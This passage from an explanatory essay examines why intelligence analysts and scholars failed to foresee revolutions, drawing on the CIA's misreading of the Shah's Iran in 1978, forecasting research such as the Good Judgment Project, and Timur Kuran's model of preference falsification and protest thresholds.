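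Researchers try to get round this with a list experiment, which lets people express a view without revealing it to the interviewer. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) ran several in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?*. In one, they divided about 1,600 Russians at random into two groups. The first group saw a list of three politicians, and the second saw the same three plus Putin. Interviewers asked each person how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. The first group supported 1.11 on average and the second 1.92. Because the groups were chosen at random, the difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin.

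When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The gap between that figure and the list estimate was small enough to be due to chance, and Frye and colleagues concluded that his popularity was mostly real. However, the list method's protection for respondents made its estimate less precise. The true figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 91%, while the direct answer had a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

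The most damaging criticism came from the same researchers, who repeated the experiments between 2020 and 2022 in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023). They found much larger gaps, which seemed to show that many Russians were now hiding their opposition. But they also ran the test on Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie.

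| Survey | Putin: direct question | Putin: list estimate | Gap (points) | Castro: direct question | Castro: list estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | 88% | 79% | 9 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | 63% | 44% | 19 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Castro's support also fell when he was on a list, probably because people undercount when a list is longer, an error known as artificial deflation. Lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", produced even larger gaps, of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the ordinary polls suggested, though they can't be sure. If the error varies from one politician to another, the lists can't measure anyone's popularity.

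Even a perfect poll could soon be out of date. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) gave Russians different information about Putin's popularity and found that this changed their own support for him. The change appeared to be genuine. A ruler's support could therefore fall quickly once people learned that others had turned against him.

### Signals and noise

Agencies can also have too much information. Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic case for this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, which are clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory material around them. Washington had plenty of signals in 1941 because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but the signals were much easier to pick out after the attack. Treverton similarly says that before the attacks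 of 11 September 2001, warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix went unexplored amid too many other possible threats.

The reports on the Shah's mood in 1978 show how hard the sorting can be. On 8 May the American ambassador found him "tired and depressed, almost listless". By 10 July he seemed to have got over his indecision. He looked very fit on 13 August, dispirited on 28 August and rather better on 10 September. Devlin and Jervis could see a pattern once they separated these reports from everything else that reached the CIA. They thought the analysts could have raised a warning without knowing why the Shah was indecisive, because the effects of his indecision mattered more than its cause.

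Other signals never reached the people who needed them. In one telegram, the embassy identified Khomeini as the movement's symbolic leader and stressed that Islam was a deep part of most Iranians' lives. But Charles Naas, a State Department specialist on Iran, pointed out that much of the reporting was sent as airgrams and in other low-level forms that senior officials would not normally see.

Collecting more reports can make the important ones harder to find. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 reports on a country matter. If a bigger effort brings in 10,000 reports, of which 20 matter, the agency has twice as many useful reports, but its analysts must read 500 reports on average to find each one, instead of 100.

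### How much does missing information explain?

Missing information explains more in the Iran case than in the others. The United States neglected facts it could easily have gathered, and the Shah hid his cancer, which mattered a great deal. Had the CIA known all this, it could hardly have written in August 1978 that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation. A sensible forecast might have resembled the State Department's gloomier draft of late September. But its drafters did not know about the cancer either, so missing information can't fully explain the CIA's confidence. Foreign governments and journalists mostly did no better, and Jervis knows of no country that was deeply alarmed much before November.

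A lack of information is a weaker explanation in other cases. The CIA and the other American agencies disagreed about Gorbachev's prospects in November 1989 even though they were working on the same estimate. In Cairo in January 2011, the protests were on television, and the important unknown was whether the army would stand by Mubarak. If the generals had not yet decided, spies could not have discovered their decision. The public record on Syria is too thin to show what the agencies lacked. In most of these cases, better collection would have given governments reason to be less certain that a regime would last, but could not have shown when it would fall.

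## Did analysts misread the information they had?

In December 1977 the American embassy in Tehran told Washington it had "no doubt the authorities are prepared to reimpose order forcefully" if student protests continued. CIA analysts, Western journalists and even one of the Shah's Marxist critics believed much the same. This belief was central to the post-mortem that Jervis and Devlin wrote for Robert Bowie, the CIA's head of analysis. Jervis later published the post-mortem with replies from CIA officials, who disputed parts of it.

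### The crackdown that never came

The Shah had a large and loyal army, and he had used it to crush protests in 1963. Analysts assumed he would do so again if protests ever endangered his throne. Because he had not done so in 1978, they concluded that the protests could not be very dangerous. Their logic was valid, but their assumption was wrong. The Shah did not use massive force even when the danger became very serious.

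A hypothetical example shows how much depended on the assumption that the Shah would crush any serious threat. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the threat is serious, and is 95% sure that the Shah would crack down if it were. Suppose also that he would not crack down on a minor threat. If no crackdown comes, the analyst should, by the rules of probability, cut the 30% to about 2%. An analyst who sees only a 50% chance of a crackdown on a serious threat should cut it to about 18%, and one who thinks the Shah would never use force should leave it at 30%. Analysts who were confident that the Shah would use force therefore took his restraint as a sign that the threat was minor.

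The analysts could not tell from the Shah's restraint that they had misjudged him, because a ruler who holds back in June may still use force in July. Only protests so large that he had to use force or fall could test their belief that he would act, and by then a warning would be of little use. Jervis accepts that a belief can be hard to disprove and still be true, but he faults the analysts for not noticing the problem. They held the belief too confidently and never told officials that evidence against it would arrive too late.

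Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, said afterwards that he still believed "well into October" that the Shah would step in. Two developments that month changed people's minds. Strikes spread to the oilfields, where soldiers could break up a crowd but not produce oil. The Shah also gave in to almost all the strikers' economic demands, which was hard to reconcile with the picture of him as a decisive ruler.

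The analysts' other main belief was that the opposition would split, since many of its moderates seemed willing to keep a weakened monarchy. This belief had the same flaw as the first, because each month without a split showed only that it had not happened yet. The two beliefs also conflicted. Massive force would probably have united the Shah's opponents, but the longer he waited for them to split, the harder it became to crush them.

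### What the analysts could have noticed

There were some signs that the Shah was reluctant to use full force. In early November 1977 the embassy observed that peaceful protests had not brought the "crackdown expected by many". Later that month the Shah sent a gang to break up a large, peaceful meeting, but he soon restrained his secret police again. In September 1978 his generals had to persuade him to impose martial law. Jervis admits that none of this proved the Shah would never use full force, and these signs stand out mainly in hindsight.

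American policy was a plainer clue. Throughout the crisis, and most strongly in late October 1978, American officials urged the Shah to avoid repression. The analysts knew this, yet they predicted that he would use it. CIA rules barred them from commenting on American policy. When Jervis asked them about the contradiction, they were startled and said they had never noticed it. James Wirtz, an intelligence scholar who studied under Jervis, makes the same criticism in Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*. He thinks American agencies still do poorly at assessing the effects of American policy.

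The analysts also inferred too little from the protesters' persistence. In September 1978, analysts drafting a national estimate wrote that the threat of force would "deter all but the most virulent opposition". By then soldiers had fired on demonstrators several times, and people kept coming back. Jervis argues that the drafters could have inferred that people who came despite a credible threat must have hated the regime intensely. He and Devlin could think of no other recent case in which unarmed crowds had repeatedly faced a united army that was willing to shoot. The analysts had probably grown used to the protests.

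### Why nobody challenged the belief

The Shah's record made his fall hard to imagine. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American analysts had estimated that he probably could not survive, and he had outlasted most of the people who predicted his end. Analysts who knew this history did not want to repeat the mistake.

The unrest also grew slowly, with lulls. Jervis imagines an analyst who fell into a coma in the autumn of 1977 and woke the following summer. The strength of the opposition would have amazed that analyst, who would probably have questioned everything. Analysts who had followed events throughout compared each riot with the previous month's and adjusted their views a little at a time.

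Written predictions might have helped. In August 1978 the embassy thought that a new prime minister, some cabinet changes and a serious campaign against corruption might satisfy the moderates. Within weeks the Shah had gone much further, and the moderates were still not satisfied. If anyone had gone back to the August cable, they might have asked whether any concession would be enough. Jervis wanted analysts to write down what should not happen if they were right, such as the Shah tolerating more than a certain amount of disorder without cracking down, so that they would notice when events contradicted them.

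The CIA's routines discouraged this kind of reflection. Political analysts cared most about getting items into the agency's daily publications, which resembled newspapers. One of the longer articles, published on 14 September 1978, covered the Shah's mood, the army's loyalty and the state of the opposition in paragraphs of two or three sentences each. Between mid-1977 and November 1978 the CIA produced no paper whose main subject was whether the regime could be overthrown.

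The national estimate should have addressed that question, but its drafters mostly adjusted the wording. In July they wrote that "all significant elements" of the power structure supported the Shah, "sometimes without great enthusiasm". By September they had changed "all" to "most" and "sometimes" to "often". The changes suggest that someone had become less confident, but a reader could have noticed this only by comparing the two drafts.

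Few people were in a position to argue with the analysts. Colleagues deferred to the senior political analyst because he knew Iran so well. He rarely discussed the country in depth with the CIA's economists, although inflation and inequality were feeding the unrest. The political analysts seldom spoke to Henry Precht, the State Department's Iran director and probably the most pessimistic official in the government. In October the CIA's national intelligence officer for the region turned pessimistic too. He lost faith in the analysts' judgement, so he stopped having full discussions with them when they most needed to hear his doubts.

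### The CIA's replies

Bowie thought the post-mortem had treated the Shah's fall as inevitable when it was not. He pointed out that estimates had "cried wolf" for nearly twenty years, so a careful analyst had good reason to wait for persuasive evidence. Klaus Knorr, a Princeton political scientist on the CIA's Senior Review Panel, praised the post-mortem but found it a little harsh, because nobody can completely set aside what they know about the outcome.

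Knorr also reread the older estimates. In the early 1960s, estimators had written that rapid development would destabilize Iran and that a violent upheaval was almost certain in the long run. From 1966 on, they described the Shah as secure, and Knorr could not explain the change. If his reading was right, the analysts of 1978 had inherited a misreading that was at least a decade old when the riots began.

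David Blee, the national intelligence officer until July 1978, broadly agreed with the post-mortem about the two mistaken beliefs but corrected its account of how the national estimate began. The post-mortem described the estimate as routine, but Blee had proposed it because he was worried about the Shah's opponents. He had called it "Iran: How Reliable an Ally?" and remembered that the Pentagon's representatives had orders to oppose the title because it cast doubt on military aid to Iran. Jervis accepts the correction about the estimate's origin, but he found no evidence that policy had distorted the analysts' judgements. Bruce Palmer, a retired general on the panel, considered Iran more a failure of policy than of intelligence.

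The harshest reply came from William Leonhart, a former ambassador who also sat on the panel. He complained that the post-mortem kept calling for more probing and more thorough weighing of evidence without saying what analysts would have learned from it. The objection is fair, and Jervis's later summary of the case largely answers it.

### Less certain rather than opposite

Jervis concludes that better analysis would have made the judgements on Iran less certain but would not have reversed them. He thinks the same of the American estimates of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. The analysts' inferences about Iran were reasonable, and at some points they explained the evidence better than the view that turned out to be right.

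In the hypothetical calculation too, an analyst with realistic doubts about the Shah would still have expected him to survive, but would have put the chance of a serious threat at 18% instead of 2%. That difference would have mattered to anyone planning for his fall, because an official can reasonably ignore a 2% chance of losing a major ally but not an 18% chance.

A single case can't show that the faults Jervis found caused the failure, since the CIA may have had the same faults when it was right. The agency had little material for comparing its failures with its successes. Its review of its post-mortem programme (CIA, 1977) mentions only one paper about an intelligence success, which was also the only paper that any senior official had requested.

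### The 1983 panel and the Browne review

In 1983 the Senior Review Panel, by then with some new members, reviewed the estimates that preceded a series of surprises, including the Shah's fall and the revolution in Ethiopia. Leonhart, Willis Armstrong and two others wrote the review. In *The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting*, they argued that analysts had usually picked the one future they thought most likely and written about that. The most likely future is nearly always a continuation of the present, so this habit hid the possibility of a sharp break.

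A forecast that gives only the most likely outcome can mislead even when it is the best available guess. If a regime has an 80% chance of surviving the year, "the regime will survive" is the best single prediction, but it omits the 20% chance that the regime will fall. Lim lists reporting only the most likely outcome among the causes of the failure in Iran. He also notes that the panel cited a CIA paper of 8 August 1978 suggesting that change would come soon. That same month, the agency issued its judgement that Iran was not even "prerevolutionary". The CIA's 1984 course for analysts, *Intelligence Successes and Failures*, scheduled ninety minutes for the panel's account of the causes of failure.

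Nicholas Browne, a British diplomat, completed a book-length study of Britain's policy on Iran for the Foreign Office in 1979. He found that the embassy's conclusions about the Shah's position had "consistently proved to be too optimistic", according to *The fall of the Shah and a missed moment* (2010), a press feature. The embassy had overstated the Shah's personal popularity, known too little about Khomeini's followers and failed to foresee how fast events would move. Anthony Parsons, the ambassador, later claimed to have had no illusions about the regime's popularity, which is hard to reconcile with Browne's findings. Parsons did not speak openly to the Shah about his political problems until September 1978, and Browne thought that most of the damage had been done by then.

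The British prime minister, James Callaghan, judged the situation better. In early November 1978, Parsons reported that the Shah had "recovered his morale". Callaghan warned the Foreign Office against relying too much on this optimism and wrote, "I wouldn't give much for the Shah's chance", according to files quoted by The Independent. His lack of special knowledge of Iran may have helped, though Washington was also growing alarmed by then.

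Browne, Jervis and the panel all describe people who expected the present to continue and treated signs of trouble as temporary. As a remedy, the panel wanted analysts to set out several possible futures, while Jervis wanted them to test their assumptions. British diplomats concluded from Browne's study that they should get out and gather information from people beyond the elite. One former ambassador to Iran used to check his staff's shoes for dirt as a sign that they had done so.

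All three reviews were written after the Shah fell, and hindsight affects everyone involved. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied the psychology of analysis, reviewed experiments showing that once people know how things turned out, they cannot accurately recall what they used to think. In a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, he concludes that analysts overrate their judgements and their critics underrate them.

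### Structured techniques

Douglas MacEachin, a former head of CIA analysis, argues in the foreword to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that experts fall into the same traps as everyone else. The CIA's senior Iran analyst is a good example.

Heuer's best-known remedy is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, then lists the evidence and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them is set aside as useless for choosing. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. Applied to the Shah in September 1978, a simple version might look like this:

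| Evidence | The Shah will use massive force if he has to | The Shah will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| No massive crackdown so far | Consistent | Consistent |
| The army is loyal and will obey orders | Consistent | Consistent |
| He makes bigger concessions as unrest grows | Doubtful | Consistent |
| His generals had to talk him into martial law | Doubtful | Consistent |

The top two rows don't help distinguish between the hypotheses, yet the analysts relied heavily on both rows. They wrote a lot about whether the Shah could use force and little about whether he was willing to. But the table was made with hindsight. An analyst who was sure of the Shah's strength could have marked the concessions as a clever attempt to divide his opponents, and the table would have supported the old conclusion.

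Experiments have given ACH little support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their initial view, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes an experiment in which 50 intelligence analysts worked on the same invented problem, which had known correct probabilities. Those who were trained in ACH and used it were slightly less accurate than those who worked as they liked.

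Simple arithmetic did much better in that experiment. Many analysts' probabilities for competing hypotheses did not add up to 100%. Mandel and his colleagues cut the typical error by 61% by correcting this and then averaging the answers of several analysts.

These were small studies, and an invented problem with a fixed set of answers can't show whether ACH helps people think of a possibility that nobody has considered. That could be its main value in anticipating upheaval. Jack Davis, who spent decades at the CIA, came to see structured methods as insurance against relying on unaided judgement, informal debate and the boss's opinion. He admitted in a speech quoted in the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* that it took him about 20 years to appreciate them fully. His experience deserves some weight, but an organisation that makes its analysts use a method should have better evidence that it works.

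### The Good Judgment Project

Much better evidence supports the methods of the Good Judgment Project, the university team that won IARPA's forecasting contest. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned many of them to different working conditions to measure what each condition added. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) reports the results of the first two years.

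Training taught volunteers to start from base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, by Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), found that this training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11% over four years of the contest. Putting forecasters in teams where they could share information and question each other's reasons improved accuracy further. The project also put the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, together in elite teams, and they did even better.

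In the last step, the project combined many people's forecasts statistically, giving more weight to people with good records. It then pushed the result away from 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is cautious as a result. If several people say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence probably justifies more than 70%. One common formula squares the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%. Mandel and Barnes's adjustment to the Canadian forecasts worked in a similar way.

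A more famous claim about the project is less secure. In 2013 the columnist David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post that its best forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret material. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* also says that new forecasting methods have outperformed highly trained analysts, though it calls much of the research immature. The analysts in Ignatius's comparison traded on a prediction market inside the intelligence community, and the market's prices served as the forecasts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts*, argue that much of the gap may come from the project's better way of combining forecasts, rather than from better forecasters. The comparison therefore can't show that talented amateurs forecast better than professionals, or that secret information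 has no value.

The project corrected several of the faults that Jervis found. Its forecasters had to give numerical forecasts and argue with each other, and they were scored once the outcomes were known. But they answered questions written by other people. In 1978 the CIA never asked its analysts the question that mattered about Iran, and superforecasters given only the agency's usual questions would not have answered it either.

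### Why Betts thought such failures inevitable

Richard Betts published *Analysis, War, and Decision* in October 1978, while the Shah's government was losing control. He argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence about the future is ambiguous and analysts need existing beliefs to make sense of it. Those beliefs will sometimes lead them to explain away the reports that matter.

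Betts also thought that each reform tends to create a new problem. If analysts warn of the worst case every time, officials stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. In Iran, for example, analysts in the early 1960s had warned about the Shah's weakness, but he survived, and their successors learned to trust in his strength.

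Jervis agrees that failures will recur, partly because the worst ones often involve exceptions to rules that usually hold. No other unarmed crowd in recent memory had beaten an army like the Shah's, so a well-read analyst had more reason than most to expect him to win. Even if failures are inevitable, some methods can produce fewer of them, and the Good Judgment Project shows that average accuracy can improve. Betts favoured modest reforms, along with policies that do not depend on the forecast being right. In 1978 that would have meant preparing for an Iran without the Shah while still expecting him to stay.

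## Are revolutions unpredictable by nature?

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) sought to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. Two of his examples are Ayatollah Khomeini and Lenin. Khomeini did not expect the Shah to fall when he did. In the spring of 1978, he told close associates that the Shah would manage to put out the fire. As late as December, his aides were looking for somewhere he could live once his permission to stay in France ran out the following spring. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, predicted that a great upheaval would come to Russia but doubted that his own generation would survive long enough to witness it.

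Eastern Europeans were just as surprised in 1989. One week before the mass demonstrations that ended communist rule in Czechoslovakia, the dissident Jan Urban proposed that his group contest the elections due in June 1991, and his friends laughed at him (Tarrow 1991, *Aiming at a Moving Target*). Early in 1990, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year before, they had expected their revolution. Kuran, who suggested the question, reports in *Now out of Never* (1991) that 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% had expected it.

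These people knew their countries far better than any foreign analyst could. If they did not see a revolution coming, perhaps nobody could have, and an agency that also missed it may not have lacked spies or open minds.

### Private and public preferences

Kuran's explanation starts from the fact that people under a repressive government hide what they think. A private preference is the view a person would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference is the view they show others. Preference falsification is making the two differ out of fear or social pressure. When the Shah created a new political party four years before he fell, most prominent Iranians rushed to join. After the revolution, many said they had resented having to join, though Kuran admits that people who served a fallen regime have good reason to say so even if it is untrue.

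He describes the choice between supporting the government and the opposition with two sums. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 for complete agreement with the government to 1 for complete agreement with the opposition. Let S be the share of people the person expects to side with the opposition in public. Supporting the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x), and supporting the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x).

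The functions f and F are what people gain or lose socially by taking each side. Each rises as its side grows, because a bigger group offers more company and protection. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when a person's public position matches their private one. A person changes sides when the social payoff and the satisfaction of honesty add up to more on the other side.

Kuran leaves the benefit of living under a better government out of both sums. He assumes that people ignore this benefit when deciding whether to protest, because one person among millions can hardly affect whether the government falls. Someone who hates the regime may therefore stay at home. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry."

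A person's threshold is the share of people who must already be protesting before that person will join. In Kuran's model, it is the share at which protesting and not protesting have equal payoffs for that person. People who hate the government or can't bear to lie have low thresholds, while its supporters have high ones. More brutal policing raises everybody's threshold.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described threshold models, in which people simply respond to the number of others who have acted. Chazel (2003), in *De la question de l'imprévisibilité des révolutions*, credits Kuran with adding a motive. In Kuran's version, many people have wanted to act all along, and each new protester makes it safer for the next one to be honest about it.

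### A country of ten people

*Now out of Never* illustrates the model with a society of ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, which brings the protest to 10%. Nobody else will join until it reaches 20%, so it grows no further. To a foreign diplomat, the other nine people would look loyal.

Now suppose that a policeman insults one of the two people with a threshold of 20%, lowering that person's threshold to 10%. This person now joins the lone protester, bringing the share protesting to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20% then joins, making 30%, which is enough for the next person, and so on until 90% are protesting. The last person stays at home because they would join only if 100% were already protesting, which is impossible without them.

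Anger alone does not decide the result. Imagine a third society with one person at 0 and nine at 20%. These people are on average much more willing to revolt than those in the other two societies, but the protest never grows beyond one person.

| Society | Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Final size of protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47% | 10% |
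| One threshold lowered | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46% | 90% |
| Angrier | 0, then nine people at 20 | 18% | 10% |

Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. A forecaster who watched only food prices or unemployment would have had little success predicting that violence.

### Could a survey find the difference?

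A pollster could try to learn the ten people's thresholds by asking each how large a protest would have to be before they joined. Few people could answer precisely, because they have never been in that position. Someone might honestly say 20% when 10% would have been enough, and that one error would lead the pollster to expect calm instead of a revolution.

A larger population makes the problem worse. Suppose a country consists of 100 groups of equal size, with thresholds of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%. The groups join the protest one after another until everyone is protesting. If the group with the 10% threshold had a threshold of 11% instead, the protest would stop at 10% of the population.

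To tell the two versions of this country apart, a pollster would have to determine whether 11% or 10% of people have thresholds of 10% or lower. A poll of 1,000 people would be expected to find about 110 such people in one version and about 100 in the other, with a margin of error of roughly 19 either way. A sample of about 14,000 could separate the two, but only if everyone reported their threshold truthfully and to within one percentage point. People who fear the police won't do that, and even the list experiments that researchers ran in Russia to get around such fear were far too imprecise to detect a one-point difference.

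### The moment and the regime

Under the model, the moment of a revolution is very hard to predict because almost anything might lower the one threshold that matters. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran told Yascha Mounk that dozens of self-immolations had led to nothing before Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire in December 2010. Bouazizi's act, he said, was caught on video that spread quickly, and enough Tunisians identified with him. An analyst who had raised the alarm after each earlier case would have been wrong every time.

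It is a different matter to predict which regimes are brittle, meaning that a small shock could bring them down. Kuran proposed a measure of this in 1989, which he called revolutionary potential. It is the share of the public that a revolution would bring over to the opposition, minus the jump in the opposition's expected support that would be needed to set the revolution off. He worked it out for several invented societies, including these three:

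| Society | Open opposition now | Jump in expected support needed | Opposition after a revolution | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0% | No jump would be enough | No revolution possible | 0 |
| Less secure | 0% | More than 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Brittle | 0% | More than 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

Nobody protests in any of the three, so they would look equally calm to an outside observer. But the underlying difference between them is large, unlike the tiny one between the ten-person societies, so rough information might reveal it. Analysts could look for signs that many people privately oppose the government or that protesting has become less dangerous.

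Some information about people's private political views existed in Eastern Europe well before 1989. According to *Now out of Never*, surveys of East Europeans travelling in the West suggested that communist parties would win at most a tenth of the vote in free elections. Czechoslovakia's government ran its own opinion polls and warned researchers that the results were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Such figures showed that a government depended on fear, and therefore on its willingness to keep intimidating people, but they could not show when it would fall.

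A government that eases repression lowers thresholds, even if its reforms are popular. Kuran thinks this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, apparently to pre-empt President Carter's campaign for human rights. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville had noticed the same pattern in the French Revolution, and wrote that "the most perilous moment for a bad government" is when it tries to reform. Eased repression is a useful warning sign but far from a sufficient one, since many governments have survived it.

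The model is therefore compatible with probability forecasts. *Large predictions in history* (2013), an essay sceptical of grand historical forecasts, gives the example of a steel cable rated for 90,000 pounds and loaded with 120,000. An engineer might put the chance of failure at 40% without knowing which strand will snap first. Similarly, an analyst could estimate the chance of an uprising against a brittle regime without knowing who will start the protests. In 1989 Kuran hoped that researchers might soon be able to track a society's revolutionary potential, because a German institute was working on ways to detect changes in private opinion.

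Any such forecast must also account for the rarity of revolutions. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) describes computer simulations of many individuals reacting to each other, which test whether Kuran's theory can do this. If every small shock could topple every unpopular government, hardly any of these governments would last a year. Most repressive governments must therefore be able to survive small shocks most of the time, which is encouraging for anyone trying to identify the few that can't.

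Kuran excludes coups without popular participation from his theory, so forecasters can't use it to excuse a failure to foresee such coups. He also excludes regimes that fall after long civil wars, because the conflict is visible for years. The theory may still help explain why the fall of Kabul in 2021 and Damascus in 2024 was hard to foresee, since soldiers had to decide whether to keep fighting while others were giving up. A soldier's decision to desert probably depends on how many others have deserted, much as a protester's decision depends on the size of the crowd.

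### Why revolutions look inevitable afterwards

The original ten-person society had no revolution, even though its people had almost exactly the same grievances as those in the society that did. A historian who interviewed the nine protesters after the revolution might still reasonably conclude that the government had been doomed, because most of them would have real grievances. Few books explain why a revolution did not occur, so historians have few such cases for comparison.

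Witnesses' accounts are also unreliable, because once a revolution has won, people are safer claiming that they had opposed the old regime for years. Some of those who marched may never have opposed it at all, since people can also feign support for a revolution once it looks likely to succeed. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments, having just seen how quickly public support can vanish, often turn on their own supporters.

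He gives several examples of explanations that were too simple. Some writers attributed the Iranian revolution to disappointment over falling oil revenues after 1975, but economic shocks in the 1970s hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India without causing revolutions. Marxist historians pointed to increasing strikes before the Russian Revolution, but there were far fewer strikes in the decade before it than in the previous decade. Tocqueville wrote both that the French Revolution had taken the world by surprise and that it had been inevitable.

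A forecasting model based only on successful revolutions will give too much weight to grievances, because they are easy to find wherever a revolution has happened. Including countries where people were just as unhappy but the government survived would correct this.

### Could anyone have foreseen 1989?

The sociologist Jack Goldstone disagreed with this pessimism. In an essay in *Debating Revolutions* (1995), edited by the historian Nikki Keddie, he argued that scholars could and should have foreseen the revolutions of 1989–91. He thought they failed because experts on the Soviet bloc had the data and experts on revolutions knew what to look for, but the two groups did not work together.

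According to Chazel, Goldstone named three conditions that together make a revolution likely. First, the state loses control of its resources and its ability to make people obey. Second, elites turn away from the state and compete fiercely with each other. Third, a large part of the population is ready to be mobilised for protest. A country that goes from having none of these conditions to having all three has moved from stability towards a revolutionary situation.

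Chazel accepts this but denies that it amounts to a prediction, because the conditions do not determine whether people will mobilise. Goldstone's conditions are best understood as a test of how brittle a state is. Analysts who used them in the 1980s may well have worried more about Eastern Europe, as Goldstone argues, but they could not have predicted that the Berlin Wall would open in November 1989. Goldstone also chose his conditions after the outcome was known. A fair test would apply them in advance to every country, including those where no upheaval followed, as statistical modellers have tried to do.

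Keddie, a specialist on Iran, concluded from the Iranian case that events with drastic consequences need not have equally large causes, an idea Chazel credits her with helping to introduce. If a revolution can depend on a ruler's illness or a newspaper article, looking for large causes won't be enough to predict it.

The sociologist Randall Collins had a better claim than Goldstone, because he made his forecast beforehand. Around 1980 he wrote an essay predicting the decline of the Soviet empire, and published it in a book in 1986. His theory, based on geography and war, was that an empire that overextends itself, especially in foreign wars it loses, becomes less legitimate at home and harder to hold together. According to *On collapse of USSR*, a message posted to an academic mailing list, the specialists on the Soviet Union thought he was "nuts".

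Collins deserves credit for this, but a single success is weak evidence for a theory. Sanderson (1995), a sociologist writing on the same mailing list, confirmed that Collins had made the prediction but suspected that it might have been "a piece of luck". To judge the theory, one would need to know how many overextended empires survived when it implied they would collapse. The United States also lost a costly war, in Vietnam, but survived, which Collins attributed to its much stronger economy. That may be true, but exceptions like this make the theory harder to test. In 1969, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and he expected a war with China to destroy it. It did collapse, but seven years after that date and for a different reason.

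In May 1995 the American Journal of Sociology published a symposium on prediction in which Collins defended his approach. Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argued that concealed preferences would keep revolutions unpredictable. Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, thought that no single model fits all revolutions, because the same causes combine in different ways and lead to different results. He therefore wanted scholars to study recurring processes, such as how soldiers come to change sides, rather than look for one standard sequence. If Tilly was right, forecasters should be wary of any fixed checklist, including Goldstone's.

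Kuran accepts that structural conditions matter. He told Mounk that without them there would be no large group of people hiding their opposition. But he objects that the same conditions exist in many countries where no revolution occurs. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know that a particular government will fall, but a weaker one to someone who puts the chance at 20%. If one in five countries with these conditions has an upheaval within a few years, the conditions are worth watching.

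His model treats private preferences as fixed, so that a revolution only reveals what people already wanted. Chazel objects that people also change their minds during a revolution, which makes prediction even harder, and cites the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig. In October and early November, the crowds wanted a democratic East Germany and chanted "We are the people". By December, many wanted to unite with West Germany, and "We are one people" was replacing the earlier slogan. Even a perfect survey in September could not have measured a preference that people had not yet formed.

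### Measured limits in other social systems

Revolutions are too rare for anyone to measure precisely how predictable they are. Researchers have measured the predictability of other social outcomes, for which they have far more data.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) scored the predictions on a scale where 1 was perfect and 0 was no better than predicting the average for everybody.

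The best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complicated machine-learning models did little better than a simple model that used four pieces of information. The experiment can't show whether the missing accuracy was due to facts that nobody recorded or to events after the age of nine that nobody could have known about.

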